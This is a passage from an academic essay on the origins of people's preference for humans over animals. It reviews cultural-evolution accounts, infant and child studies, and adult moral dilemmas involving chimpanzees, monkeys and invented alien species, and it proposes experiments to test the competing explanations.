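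Boyd and Richerson also argue that people tend to copy whatever is common, whoever is prestigious and whatever seems to succeed. A girl who copies the majority will rank chickens where her neighbors do, even if no chicken has ever threatened anyone she knows. An attitude can therefore outlast its cause. Copying the majority can't explain how the attitude became common, but profit might have helped it spread. If people who used animals freely did well, others would have copied their methods and perhaps their attitudes too.

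Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, argue that Buchanan and Powell underrate the role of cultural evolution and overrate that of explicit reasoning. They say that campaigns such as abolitionism only looked sudden, because the norms and institutions that made them possible had evolved culturally over thousands of generations. Favoritism toward humans could have developed the same way. Tribal instincts extend only to a tribe, so something else must have extended people's loyalty to all of humanity, and laws, religions and trading customs that accumulated over a long time may have done so.

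### Security and factory farming

If concern for animals is a luxury good, it should grow as people become richer and safer. Buchanan and Powell think it has. They observe that widespread moral regard for animals, like the condemnation of slavery, is recent and roughly follows the gains in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. But they give no figures on animals, and over the same period literacy also spread, governments became more responsive to public opinion, and people moved to cities where they no longer slaughtered their own food.

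The same wealth paid for factory farming. Rich societies pass laws against cruelty while confining far more animals than their poorer ancestors did. Buchanan and Powell can reply that wealth makes it easier both to buy meat and to care about animals, and that a shopper who buys cheap chicken may still care more about animals than a medieval farmer did. That is possible, but it makes their claim harder to check, because concern could rise while animals' lives got worse. Kasperbauer disputes the evidence that people are overcoming their psychological tendencies toward animals at all.

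Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that accepting the luxury-good hypothesis means conceding most of the evoconservatives' position. Inclusive attitudes are most needed in places with conflict and poverty, where the hypothesis predicts they are least likely. Sauer would rely on well-designed institutions, which can protect outsiders without first changing how people feel about them. Farmed animals pose a different problem, because many of the worst conditions are in prosperous countries, where inclusive attitudes should be achievable according to the hypothesis. This suggests that prosperity is not enough to end those conditions.

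Some societies seem to have acquired the luxury long before anyone had a modern standard of living, since Jains, Hindus and Buddhists were already practicing vegetarianism. Buchanan and Powell answer that they may have avoided meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation and not for the animals' sake. This answer doesn't explain why people came to believe that killing an animal would make the killer less likely to escape. One possible reason is that they already thought killing animals was wrong.

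### Whether the view can be refuted

Buchanan and Powell's theory is compatible with many different outcomes. They say favorable conditions make inclusive morality possible but don't guarantee it, so a safe, rich society that ignores animals doesn't contradict the theory. If a safe society turns against outsiders, its members may have falsely believed they were in danger. If attitudes don't change when conditions do, old customs may be preserving them.

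The theory fits two opposite accounts of early human life, since Buchanan and Powell say either could have produced today's flexibility. They think our ancestors probably always lived in competing groups and favored their own. But they also consider the possibility that early humans lived in tiny families and rarely met anyone else. Kindness to any human would then have mostly helped relatives, as the misfiring-kinship explanation supposes, and culture would have narrowed this kindness later, as groups grew and clashed. Which account is true matters a great deal for the origin of speciesism, because under the second, a preference for humans in general could be older than tribalism.

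Still, some results would count against the theory. It implies that strong concern for outsiders shouldn't be widespread and stable among people who are hungry, sick and under attack. Researchers could measure how threatened people feel before measuring their attitudes, so that no one could invent a perceived threat afterward to explain the results. Buchanan and Powell predict that gains in inclusiveness erode when harsh conditions return or when enough people believe they have. Concern for animals should therefore fall during a famine or an epidemic, even among people who have only been led to expect one.

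The broader idea that culture sets the boundary is harder to test. Sauer notes that people divide insiders from outsiders by somewhat arbitrary features, and that supporting one soccer club over another can be a harmless way to do this. If culture can attach loyalty to almost anything, we should expect some societies to treat certain animals as full insiders whose interests count as much as a human's. The more societies researchers study without finding one, the more likely it is that something besides culture sets the boundary. That could be an evolved bias or the usefulness of animals to people everywhere.

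The flexible view also makes different predictions from the other two. Suppose two communities teach children the same doctrine about animals, but one is safe and the other is poor and often attacked. If teaching alone leads people to discount animals, they should do so about equally in both communities. If the flexible view is right, the doctrine should take hold more firmly in the dangerous community, and people raised there should go on discounting animals more even after moving somewhere safe. Researchers testing this would have to rule out that the poorer community discounts animals more because it depends on them more.

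Danger should also strengthen whatever boundary people have learned, including one that doesn't separate humans from other animals. In a community that regards certain animals as its own people, an outside threat should make members more protective of those animals and less concerned about human strangers. The coalitional view predicts this only if the animals behave like allies, and the cultural view gives no reason to expect the threat to matter.

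## Evidence from infants and children

Communities differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell by comparing them what shapes people's attitudes to animals. Age provides other evidence. A newborn has learned almost nothing about people or pigs, and a five-year-old has learned much less than an adult, so the age at which the preference for humans appears might rule out some explanations of its origin.

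### What infants look at

Two-day-old babies turned toward faces and face-like patterns more than toward equally complex patterns that didn't resemble a face, in experiments reviewed in *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015). One theory is that babies are born with a mechanism for detecting members of their own species. Simion and Di Giorgio think a simpler bias could be enough, because newborns like patterns with more detail in the upper half, and a face has two eyes above one mouth. In their laboratory, newborns even preferred a scrambled face to a real one when most of the scrambled face's features were near the top.

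Other newborn animals also attend to heads. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, studied newly hatched chicks because, unlike human babies in a hospital, chicks can be tested before they have seen any face. An inborn interest in heads may therefore be much older than humanity, and it need not favor humans over anything else with a head.

A preference for human faces over other animals' faces would be more relevant to speciesism. According to Simion and Di Giorgio, newborns showed no such preference when researchers matched a human face and a monkey face for contrast and fineness of detail. But *Staring death in the face*, a paper on how chimpanzees look at skulls, describes another experiment in which newborns looked more at human faces than at those of other primates, but not more at human bodies. Babies of three and a half months preferred both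 human faces and human bodies.

By three months, babies prefer human faces to monkey faces. They also prefer faces from their own ethnic group by that age, though newborns show no such preference. Most babies see far more faces of one ethnic group than of others, and hardly any monkeys, so familiarity could explain both preferences.

Experiments on monkeys support this explanation. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing any faces. They were still drawn to faces, but showed no preference between those of monkeys and humans. After seeing only monkey faces or only human faces, they came to prefer the kind they had seen. *Preference for facial averageness* cites evidence that other infant macaques favored their own species' faces despite having met few monkeys. But those infants had lived with others of their own age, so they had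 seen some monkey faces, and three months of exposure had been enough for human babies to form a preference.

If anything, the way living things move seems to lead babies to group people with animals. Leddon, Waxman and colleagues note in *One animal among many?* that infants are sensitive to features humans share with other animals, such as acting on their own and moving as living things do. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* similarly holds that young children's basic distinction is between animate and inanimate things.

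Even a strong inborn preference for looking at humans would not be a moral preference. *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021) cites research finding that children and adults quickly notice frightening animals, but this attention is not evidence that they value those animals. Babies may likewise watch human faces for reasons other than valuing humans, such as being fed by them.

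### Where children place humans among animals

Jaquet took young children's belief that humans are not animals as evidence of an innate division between humans and animals. Psychologists have studied this division by asking children about the word "animal" and by testing how they reason about bodies, and the two methods produce different results.

In the best-known reasoning test, published in 1985, the psychologist Susan Carey told children in Boston that a human, a dog or a bee had an unfamiliar body part, such as an omentum, and some days later asked which other things had one (described in Medin, Waxman and colleagues, 2010, *Human-centeredness is Not a Universal Feature of Young Children's Reasoning*). Four-year-olds who had learned about the human thought many other animals had one too, especially those that resembled humans. Those who had learned about the dog thought few other animals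 had one. Older children and adults generalized from dogs about as readily as from people. Carey concluded that all children begin by using humans as the standard for other living things and later have to replace this view with a biological one.

If Carey was right, younger children should be at least as human-centered as four-year-olds. Herrmann, Waxman and Medin (2010), in *Anthropocentrism is not the first step in children's reasoning*, adapted the test for three-year-olds and found that they generalized from humans and dogs alike, whereas five-year-olds in the same city generalized more readily from humans. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that city children acquire the human-centered view between those ages.

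Children elsewhere may never acquire it. Medin and colleagues followed Carey's procedure closely and replicated her result with young children in Chicago, but not with rural children in Wisconsin, either European American or Menominee. Rural children in both groups often start fishing early and know many more animals. The Menominee, a Native American people, also have clans named after animals, and in their origin story humans came from the bear.

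In *Humans (really) are animals*, Waxman, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) then tried to change how city children reason. They taught 62 five-year-olds in the Chicago area about something called andro, telling some that people have it inside them and others that dogs do. Each child then spent three minutes with a randomly assigned book, either a story about the Berenstain Bears, who wear clothes and have birthday parties, or an encyclopedia with photographs of wild bears.

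Among children who heard the story, 87 percent of those who learned that people have andro thought that dogs have it too, but only 25 percent of those who learned that dogs have it thought that people do. Among children given the encyclopedia, the figures were 87 and 56 percent. This difference between the books could have been due to chance, but the encyclopedia group was also reliably more willing to say that bears and other animals have andro. So five-year-olds can apparently think about animals in either way, and a few pages can affect which they choose.

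Children respond much more uniformly to questions about the word "animal". Leddon and colleagues had children correct a doll who made statements such as "Humans are animals". Few children accepted that statement, even in communities where Medin and colleagues had found no human-centered reasoning.

| Community | Agreed at ages 5 to 6 | Agreed at ages 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural European American | 4% | 42% |
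| Rural Menominee | 3% | 17% |
| Chicago | 13% | 27% |

Many of the older children agreed that humans are mammals and that mammals are animals, but denied that humans are animals. Leddon and colleagues point out that English uses "animal" in two senses, one that includes humans and one that excludes them. A parent who tells a child not to eat like an animal is using the second sense. The children's denials may largely reflect how adults around them use the word, so they are weak evidence that the division between humans and animals is innate.

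Neither test concerns whose interests count for more. At five, city children in the United States treat the human body as the model for other animals' bodies, but the rescue experiments show that American children at that age hardly favor a person over a dog.

### Whom children save

Wilks and colleagues recruited 622 people for two experiments and analyzed the answers of 554. Participants imagined two sinking boats and chose which to save, or said that they couldn't decide. When 100 dogs were on one boat and one person on the other, 71 percent of the children in the first experiment saved the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults saved the person. (The paper's summary, that almost all adults put one human before 100 dogs or pigs, overstates the result for dogs.)

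In the first experiment, children might have been naming the animals they liked best, so the second asked whom "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would save. The gap between children and adults was about as large as in the first. The children did not have a higher opinion of animals' minds either, and rated the intelligence and feelings of humans, dogs and pigs much as adults did.

Caviola and colleagues then tested whether children care less about species membership itself. They told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less clever. All of them were equally able to feel pain and emotion. When a person and a monkey were equally clever, children still favored the person less than adults did. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations in the United States and 0.55 in Spain, which psychologists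 would usually call medium-sized. When the person and the monkey were equally limited, the difference was 0.84 in the United States and 0.43 in Spain.

In Poland, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues presented the choices with Lego figures on toy railway tracks and again found that children favored humans less strongly than adults did. The children attributed less capacity to feel to animals, relative to humans, than the adults did, which ought to have made them favor humans more. All the children attended Catholic religion classes at school, so if religious doctrine is an important source of the preference, those classes had not yet raised it to the adult level.

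The table compares choices between one human and one animal. Caviola and colleagues' percentages can be calculated from their published averages and standard deviations because each answer counted as −1, 0 or 1.

| Choice | Children: human / animal / undecided | Adults: human / animal / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, United States (Wilks and colleagues) | 35 / 28 / 37% | 85 / 8 / 7% |
| Pig, United States (Wilks and colleagues) | 57 / 18 / 25% | 93 / 3 / 4% |
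| Equally clever monkey, United States (Caviola and colleagues) | 36 / 22 / 41% | 66 / 3 / 31% |
| Equally clever monkey, Spain (Caviola and colleagues) | 53 / 35 / 12% | 64 / 3 / 33% |
| Dog, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 58 / 42% | 83 / 17% |
| Chimpanzee, Poland (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues) | 72 / 28% | 89 / 11% |

When Spanish participants chose between one person and five monkeys, children favored the person slightly less than adults did in all four versions of the choice, which varied how clever each side was. The differences, between 0.12 and 0.27 standard deviations, were not statistically significant. Caviola and colleagues find this hard to interpret. One possible reason for the small gap is that adults cared more about numbers. Adults tended to save five less clever people over one clever person, while children showed no reliable tendency either way. If the number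 of monkeys also swayed adults more than children, that would have hidden some of adults' greater attachment to humans.

Polish participants also decided who would get a snack. Only 16 percent of children and 29 percent of adults gave it to the person, while most of both groups gave it to the dog. People are used to giving dogs treats, so this is a poor measure of moral priority, but it suggests that answers depend a good deal on what is at stake.

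### Whether children are just even-handed

Caviola and colleagues mention another possible explanation (citing Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), which is that children may tend to treat any two options equally. In that case, the experiments would show something about how children make choices but very little about how they view animals.

Some of the American results fit this idea. The children showed no preference between a clever person and a less clever one, while adults clearly favored the clever one. Many children also said they couldn't decide between a human and an animal.

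The Spanish results are harder to explain by even-handedness. Spanish children favored the clever person over the less clever one almost as strongly as adults did, so they were willing to discriminate. When a person and a monkey were equally clever, the children were less likely than adults to say they couldn't decide, and about ten times as likely to save the monkey. In Poland, only one child used the "can't decide" option. Even-handedness probably widened the gap in the American experiments, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

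The testing method could also have contributed to the difference between children and adults. In the United States and Poland, the adults answered online, while the children spoke to a researcher in person or by video. Some children may have given the answer they thought the researcher would find kind. But Caviola and colleagues tested both age groups in person in Spain and still found a difference.

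### Whether a late preference must be a learned one

Wilks and colleagues concluded that young children may have a general bias toward humans, but that the strong adult form is probably a "socially acquired ideology". Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues went further and described speciesism as "acquired (not innate) and culturally universal". The evidence supports neither claim very well. Studies from a few Western countries can't show that speciesism is universal, and the Polish children did favor humans, though less than adults did.

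A preference that appears late in development could still have evolved, just as puberty comes late without being taught. Selection tends to produce a trait by the age at which it becomes useful, so a preference that mainly helped adults could develop in adolescence.

This reply suits the coalitional view less well than it suits others. Wilks and colleagues note that favoritism between human groups usually appears by the preschool years. If favoritism toward humans comes from the same psychology, it should appear at about the same age. But five-year-olds, who already favor some groups of people over others, value a dog nearly as much as a person.

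A defender could answer that children see dogs as on their side. In Wilks and colleagues' first experiment, children who regularly spent time with dogs slightly favored dogs, while the others slightly favored humans (averages of −2.26 and 2.40 on a scale from about −15 to 15). A smaller second experiment found no significant difference. Even if this answer explains the results for dogs, it would not easily explain why only 57 percent of the American children saved a person over a pig, since few city children know any pigs.

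Wilks and colleagues expected nine-year-olds to favor humans more than five-year-olds do, but found no reliable increase. This doesn't quite fit a simple theory of learning either, because children who absorbed the ranking gradually should favor humans more as they get older. The researchers suggest that the important lessons come in adolescence, when young people learn more about meat production and animal experiments.

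*How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* reports an earlier change. In it, 241 English children and 152 adults ranked 19 creatures in the order they would give them a life-saving medicine. On average, children aged about six to eight put the dog first, while children aged about eight to ten put the human first, as adults did. This task differs from choosing between two boats, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the change may well begin in primary school.

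In the younger group of English children, 91 percent knew that people eat chickens and 80 percent knew that people eat pigs. Nearly all the English children ate meat themselves. So the lesson they were missing can't be simply that people eat animals. They may have known much less about how the animals live and die.

Another weakness of comparing children with adults at a single time is that the two groups grew up in different decades. In both of Wilks and colleagues' experiments, older adults favored humans over dogs more than younger adults did, which the researchers think may reflect changing attitudes to animal welfare. If so, some of today's children may never come to favor humans as strongly as today's adults do. Generational change is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the Polish adults averaged only 26 years old and still favored humans much more than the children did.

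A more basic difficulty is that five-year-olds have already absorbed a lot of culture. Neldner and Wilks, in *How Do Children Value Animals?*, list love of pets among the stable patterns in children's attitudes, but adults decide whether a child has a pet. Adults also write children's picture books. According to Waxman and colleagues, books by non-Native American authors often show animals wearing clothes and surrounded by human belongings, whereas books by Native American authors rarely do. Years of stories about humanlike animals may lead a child to favor animals more than she otherwise would. Culture might therefore weaken an inborn preference for humans at first and later stop doing so, which would make the preference look newly acquired.

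Nobody knows how strong this effect is. Hearing a Berenstain Bears story made children's reasoning about bodies more human-centered, but that result doesn't show whether such stories make children more or less willing to save a bear.

### Separating teaching from maturation

The most informative experiment would resemble the one with the Japanese macaques, but it would be unethical to do with children. Researchers could instead extend Waxman and colleagues' method by giving different stories to three groups of five-year-olds' classes for a year. One group would get stories in which people raise animals for food, another would get stories in which animals are friends, and the third would get stories without animals. If the groups' rescue choices then differed and stayed different, teaching would be at least partly responsible. If they didn't, teaching could still matter, because the stories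 may have had too little influence compared with everything else the children saw and heard.

To study maturation, researchers would need to follow the same children from about age five to twenty and record when each reached puberty. Two girls in the same class will have had similar lessons about animals, but one may reach puberty two years before the other. If maturation drives the preference for humans, the girl who develops earlier should also start to favor humans more strongly earlier, whereas if lessons drive it, both girls should change at about the same time. Researchers could measure the effect of schooling by comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in their education.

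It would also help to compare communities, including some where children learn early how people use animals. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues suspect that children involved in ranching or hunting might resemble adults sooner. If the preference instead strengthened at the same age among ranchers' children, city children and children in vegetarian communities, maturation would be the better explanation.

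Rural Wisconsin would be a good place to start testing what shapes children's preference for humans. Menominee children and their European American neighbors both grow up around hunting and fishing, but they hear different stories about how humans are related to animals. If early experience of killing animals strengthens the preference, both groups should favor humans more than Chicago children of the same age do. If the stories matter more, the Menominee children should favor humans less than their neighbors do.

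## Evidence from adults' choices between humans, animals and imagined beings

Adults can answer questions that would confuse most five-year-olds, such as whether an intelligent alien should rescue a human before one of its own kind. Imaginary cases like this can separate explanations that are hard to tell apart when the choice is between a person and a pig, because people haven't grown up eating aliens or learning at school that aliens are inferior. If people favor humans because they see humanity as their own side, they should put humans before any outsider, whether alien or animal. If they have learned to look down on animals in particular, aliens should fare better than animals.

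### Chimpanzees with human abilities

Caviola and colleagues ran six experiments of this kind for *Humans first*. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analyzed the answers of the 1,919 who passed checks of their attention and understanding.

In the first experiment, participants read about scientists studying how chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans solve puzzles. Some individuals of each species acted mostly on instinct and could barely communicate. Others had some language, made simple plans and felt grief and guilt. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could suffer equally. Participants then imagined that two individuals had a deadly disease and there was medicine for only one. When the human and the chimpanzee were equally able, 77 or 78 percent of participants put the human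 first, and about 3 percent at most put the chimpanzee first. When the chimpanzee was more able, 66 percent still chose the human.

The second experiment added chimpanzees with minds enhanced to a human level or beyond. When the chimpanzee had the better mind, 53 percent of participants chose the human, which was not reliably more than half, and 29 percent chose the chimpanzee. When the human had the better mind, 85 percent chose the human. So species mattered more than ability, but ability made a considerable difference, which an account based only on group membership doesn't explain.

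Participants also gave more weight to ability when choosing between chimpanzees than when choosing between humans. In the first experiment, 48 percent favored the more able of two chimpanzees, but only 32 percent favored the more able of two humans. People might treat their own group this way, valuing members simply for belonging but expecting outsiders to earn consideration. People who had learned that all humans have equal worth would also answer this way.

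Some participants may not have believed that the minds were equal. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 41 people who rated a chimpanzee's abilities clearly below those of the matching human, but including them produced the same pattern. The researchers concede that someone could accept that the two were equal overall and still suspect that the human had some special ability, such as a better sense of right and wrong. They think this unlikely because the descriptions covered moral judgment and some of the humans were severely impaired.

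### Monkeys and aliens

People might also value humans because humans *typically* reason and plan, even though some individuals can't. Philosophers including Carl Cohen and T. M. Scanlon have defended a moral principle like this. Valuing humans this way would explain why people protect a severely disabled human but not an equally able chimpanzee.

Caviola and colleagues invented an alien species, the Atlans, to test whether ordinary people think this way. Some of the 559 participants read that Atlans typically have minds like ours, others read that Atlans' minds are typically as simple as a monkey's, and a third group read about monkeys instead. Each species also had a few exceptional members, so a simple-minded Atlan could be normal for its species or severely disabled. Participants decided whether a human or a nonhuman should get urgent help, in four combinations of simple and advanced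 minds.

The table shows the results of the first three experiments. The last three rows average the four combinations.

| Choice between a human and | Human first | Either, or flip a coin | Nonhuman first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally limited chimpanzee | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| A chimpanzee more able than the impaired human | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| An equally able chimpanzee, including enhanced ones | 70% | 27% | 3% |
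| An enhanced chimpanzee with the better mind | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| A monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |
| An alien from a simple-minded species | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| An alien from a species as intelligent as ours | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Whether the alien Atlans were typically intelligent or typically simple-minded made no significant difference to how participants treated them. People therefore don't seem to judge individuals by what is normal for their species. The result also fits poorly with the idea that people favor humans because humans can return favors, since a species that can talk, plan and take part in politics should supply better partners than one that can't.

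Participants favored humans over monkeys much more strongly than they favored humans over aliens. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a coin flip, they leaned toward the human by an average of about 1.9 points when the alternative was a monkey, 1.0 when it was an alien from a simple-minded species, and 0.8 when it was an alien from an intelligent species. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that the preference for humans is only about half as strong when the alternative is an alien instead of a monkey.

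This result is the hardest for a pure in-group account to explain. Monkeys and Atlans are both outsiders, and Atlans are arguably more foreign, since monkeys share ancestors with us. The gap also appeared when participants compared a simple-minded human with an ordinary member of a simple-minded species. A defender of the account therefore can't easily explain the gap by saying that people see aliens as potential allies, because a simple-minded Atlan is no more useful as an ally than a monkey is.

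The remaining half is hard to explain on the cultural view. Americans have not learned where Atlans rank from any doctrine or farming practice, yet more than half of them put the human first, and fewer than a tenth put the Atlan first. A simpler explanation is that many people favor whoever is one of "us", though they may instead have extended a general belief in human superiority to a new case or drawn on films in which aliens attack the Earth.

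### Willingness to harm

Participants might have pictured the Atlans as more humanlike than monkeys, as film aliens often are. Caviola and colleagues checked this in their last experiment, in which 249 people considered either a monkey or an Atlan from a simple-minded species. Some decided whom to help, and others decided whether to harm the nonhuman if that was the only way to help a human.

| Other individual | Would help the human first | Would harm the other individual to help a human |
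|---|---|---|
| Atlan | 63% | 35% |
| Monkey | 82% | 57% |

Afterward, participants rated the typical Atlan and the typical monkey as about equally intelligent (43 and 40, with a human at 100) and about equally similar to humans (45 and 46 out of 100). But they were more inclined to consider the monkey an animal (6.5 out of 7) than the Atlan (4.3). So the monkey may have done worse simply because people thought of it as an animal.

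The harm figures can't be compared directly with the help figures, because people choosing whom to help had to act whichever they chose, while people asked to harm had the option of doing nothing. If they had been forced to harm either the human or the monkey, many more would presumably have harmed the monkey. But the gap between monkeys and aliens was about as large for harming as for helping, which suggests that the same attitude affects both.

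Caviola and colleagues call the gap an exploratory finding because they noticed it by chance in one experiment and then followed it up in another. They think people may find it easier to imagine a clever alien than a clever monkey, or may feel a special obligation toward aliens. Rarity could also matter, since monkeys are common and the first alien anyone met would attract great interest. An experiment could test this by telling participants that Atlans had lived on Earth in large numbers for centuries.

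### Whom a chimpanzee or an alien should save

Someone who favors humans could be a species-relativist or a species-absolutist. Species-relativism is the view that members of each species should put their own species first, so a chimpanzee would be right to save another chimpanzee rather than a human. Species-absolutism is the view that humans count for more, or animals for less, whoever is choosing. Caviola and colleagues varied the rescuer's species to tell these views apart.

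They told 394 people about humans and chimpanzees of similar ability who were trapped in a research facility. Food could reach them only through one individual, who had to give it to either the humans or the chimpanzees. If that individual was human, 79 percent of participants thought it should feed the humans. If it was a chimpanzee, 60 percent thought it should feed the chimpanzees. A pure relativist would expect both individuals to be equally loyal to their own species, and a pure absolutist would want even the chimpanzee to feed the humans. Most participants seem to have been relativists with some bias toward humans.

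Their support for loyal chimpanzees was weak, though. When participants could also answer that either choice was equally right, their average answer was close to that midpoint if the rescuer was a chimpanzee, but still leaned clearly toward the humans if the rescuer was human. The question also confused people. More than a fifth of those recruited failed the checks, and some thought they were judging whether humans or chimpanzees were more moral. Including those who failed didn't change the pattern of results.

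The next experiment used only intelligent beings and added a second alien species, the Bredlans. The 214 participants said what a human or an Atlan should do when choosing between two individuals.

| Rescuer and choice | First individual | Flip a coin | Second individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choosing between a human and an Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan choosing between an Atlan and a human | 40% | 46% | 14% |
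| Atlan choosing between an Atlan and a Bredlan | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Human choosing between an Atlan and a Bredlan | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Many participants allowed the Atlan to save its own kind instead of a human, though more expected loyalty from the human. The last row is the cleanest test of whether people think humans are worth more absolutely, because neither individual belongs to the rescuer's species. Of the 110 people who answered, most wanted the Atlan to be neutral, 20 wanted it to save the human, and 11 wanted it to save the Bredlan. The average answer leaned slightly toward the human, so there may be some absolutism, but it is weak.

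We would expect species-relativism if favoritism toward humans comes from loyalty. Parents who put their own children first don't usually think their children matter more than anyone else's, and they expect other parents to do the same. Species-relativism fits less well with Tooby and Cosmides's idea that moral rules come out of bargaining, because a human bargaining for the human side should want aliens to save humans too. Relativism also doesn't have to be innate, since societies teach people to look after their own.

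Pro-human absolutism, the belief that humans are worth more no matter who is judging, resembles a doctrine of human superiority, so it best fits the cultural view, although Jaquet's account of tribalism also includes a belief that outsiders count for less. Caviola and colleagues expected religious people to be more absolutist, because several religions give humans a special place, but religiosity made no significant difference. This weakens the case that absolutism comes from religious teaching, at least among Americans who have all grown up around similar ideas. A secular belief in human superiority could still be responsible.

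Anti-animal absolutism, the belief that animals are worth less no matter who is judging, would explain why monkeys did worse than aliens, which in-group loyalty doesn't predict. Caviola and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from being used to treating animals as inferior, or from a long evolutionary history of conflict with them. Americans rarely eat monkeys or run from them, so either explanation has to assume that the attitude spread from a few kinds of animal to all of them. A culture that calls pigs, rats and monkeys all "animals" could easily encourage this, but an evolved bias against prey or predators would need some other reason to extend to monkeys.

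### A pet, a neighbor and a foreigner

A coalitional bias should depend on who belongs to which side, including among humans. In Topolski and colleagues' bus dilemma, 40 percent of participants would save their own pet over a foreign tourist. About 37 percent would save it over a stranger from their hometown, 23 percent over a distant cousin and 9 percent over a best friend, based on weighted averages of the published figures for women and men.

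Participants treated the foreign tourist and the hometown stranger almost alike, although a coalitional bias should favor the stranger, who is a likelier ally. The fixed order of the questions may have led some participants to repeat their answer, but personal closeness made a large difference in the same questionnaire. Only 2.4 percent of the explanations for saving the pet over the tourist expressed contempt for or distrust of foreigners.

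A defender of the coalitional view could say that people use whatever boundary separates the individuals in front of them, so towns and nations stop mattering when the alternative is an animal. That makes the willingness to save a pet harder to explain, unless a pet can also belong to "us". But most of those who saved the pet gave love as their reason, which suggests attachment to an individual more than membership of a group. This fits Caviola and Capraro's finding that people favor humans less when asked to think emotionally.

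Another 27 percent of the explanations for saving the pet avoided responsibility. People wrote that they would have been watching the pet and wouldn't have seen the tourist, or that the tourist should have been smart enough to get out of the way. Topolski and colleagues suggest that avoiding responsibility eased a conflict between love for the pet and social pressure to save human life. People usually make excuses only when they think they have broken a rule, so many who chose the pet probably still accepted that humans are supposed to come first. This fits a learned norm well, though a coalitional bias might also explain it, since people may feel guilty about betraying their own side.

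Forty-five percent of women were willing to save their own pet over the tourist, compared with 30 percent of men. The coalitional view could explain this difference if men have stronger group loyalties, as Van Vugt and Park believe. But the women may have been more attached to their pets. The difference was smaller when the pet belonged to somebody else, and it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

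### Concern and evolutionary distance

If the line between humans and animals is the most important boundary people recognize, as Jaquet argues, concern should drop sharply just beyond it. If people respond instead to signs of resemblance, concern should decline more gradually, from apes through other mammals to fish and insects.

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed pairs of photographs to Europeans online and analyzed the choices of 2,347 people. The photographs covered 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus, but excluded domesticated species, which people have bred partly to suit their own tastes. From each pair, about half of the participants chose the individual whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and the rest chose the one whose life they would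 spare.

In both kinds of choice, people chose a species less often the longer ago its ancestors had separated from ours, until the decline leveled off at a separation of roughly 600 million years. That point roughly divides jawed vertebrates from our more distant relatives, such as lampreys, insects, snails and plants. For empathy, people chose the most popular species in 91 percent of its comparisons and the least popular in 12 percent. For sparing lives, the figures were 79 and 8 percent. A few species did not fit the trend. People spared ticks less often than their evolutionary distance would predict, and oak trees and great white sharks more often.

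Miralles and colleagues found no break in empathy at the boundary between humans and other animals. They think people respond to features shared with other species, such as a face or familiar movements, through the same mental processes they use with each other. This supports the idea that people can respond mistakenly to signs of kinship or humanity in other animals. But the survey wasn't well suited to finding a break. Humans were only one of the 52 species, so nearly every pair compared two nonhumans, and a choice between a gorilla and a trout doesn't measure how far humans stand above gorillas. One unusually high score at the end of a long curve is also easy to miss.

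No species in the survey won more than 79 percent of the choices about whose life to spare, so humans, surprisingly, must have lost at least a fifth of theirs, often to species as remote as insects and plants. These Europeans seem to have favored humans less than the Americans who chose between a human and a monkey did. They may also have taken the question less seriously than they would a written dilemma because they were clicking quickly through photographs.

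Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because participants who rated Atlans and monkeys as equally similar to humans still favored the Atlans. It also doesn't explain why the Poles in Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' experiments put dogs ahead of chimpanzees. Learning may also account for part of the gradient. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, attributes it partly to biology but also points out that children's stories and films are mostly about mammals. Ragusa argues that people often feel more compassion for octopuses and bees once they learn what these animals can do.

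The gradient probably doesn't come only from the need to justify eating meat. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* that vegetarians and vegans credited most kinds of animal with more mind than meat-eaters did, but both groups rated some kinds lower than others.

### Moving the boundary

If people draw the line between "us" and "them" by perceived similarity, making animals and humans seem more alike should move the line. *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) tested this and found that it matters whether animals are compared to humans or humans to animals.

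Thirty-six Australian students first wrote for ten minutes about how humans and animals are alike. About half described animals as being like humans, and the others described humans as being like animals. The students then marked which of 26 animals they felt obliged to show concern for. Those who had likened animals to humans marked 20 on average, and the others marked 14. But students who already cared about animals may have been more likely to liken them to humans.

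In their third study, Bastian and colleagues therefore randomly assigned the topics to 109 Canadian students who ate meat. A control group wrote about how telephones are like computers.

| Essay topic | Animals the student felt concern for | Speciesism, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes animals similar to humans | 14.6 | 2.15 |
| What makes humans similar to animals | 10.7 | 2.61 |
| What makes telephones similar to computers | 10.9 | 2.54 |

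A few minutes of writing changed how many animals people cared about, so that part of the attitude is flexible. This doesn't show that the students gave animals' interests more weight against similar human interests, because none of them had to choose between a human and an animal. The speciesism scale asked about practices such as raising cattle for food and keeping wild animals in zoos. Those who wrote about animals may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

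The change may have had little to do with group membership. In the first study, and in a second that used newspaper-style articles, students who thought of animals as humanlike also credited a cow or sheep with more capacity for sensations such as pain and pleasure. This difference statistically accounted for part of their wider concern. People who learn that cows feel more than they thought have reason to care more about cows, even if they still discount a cow's pain because it isn't human.

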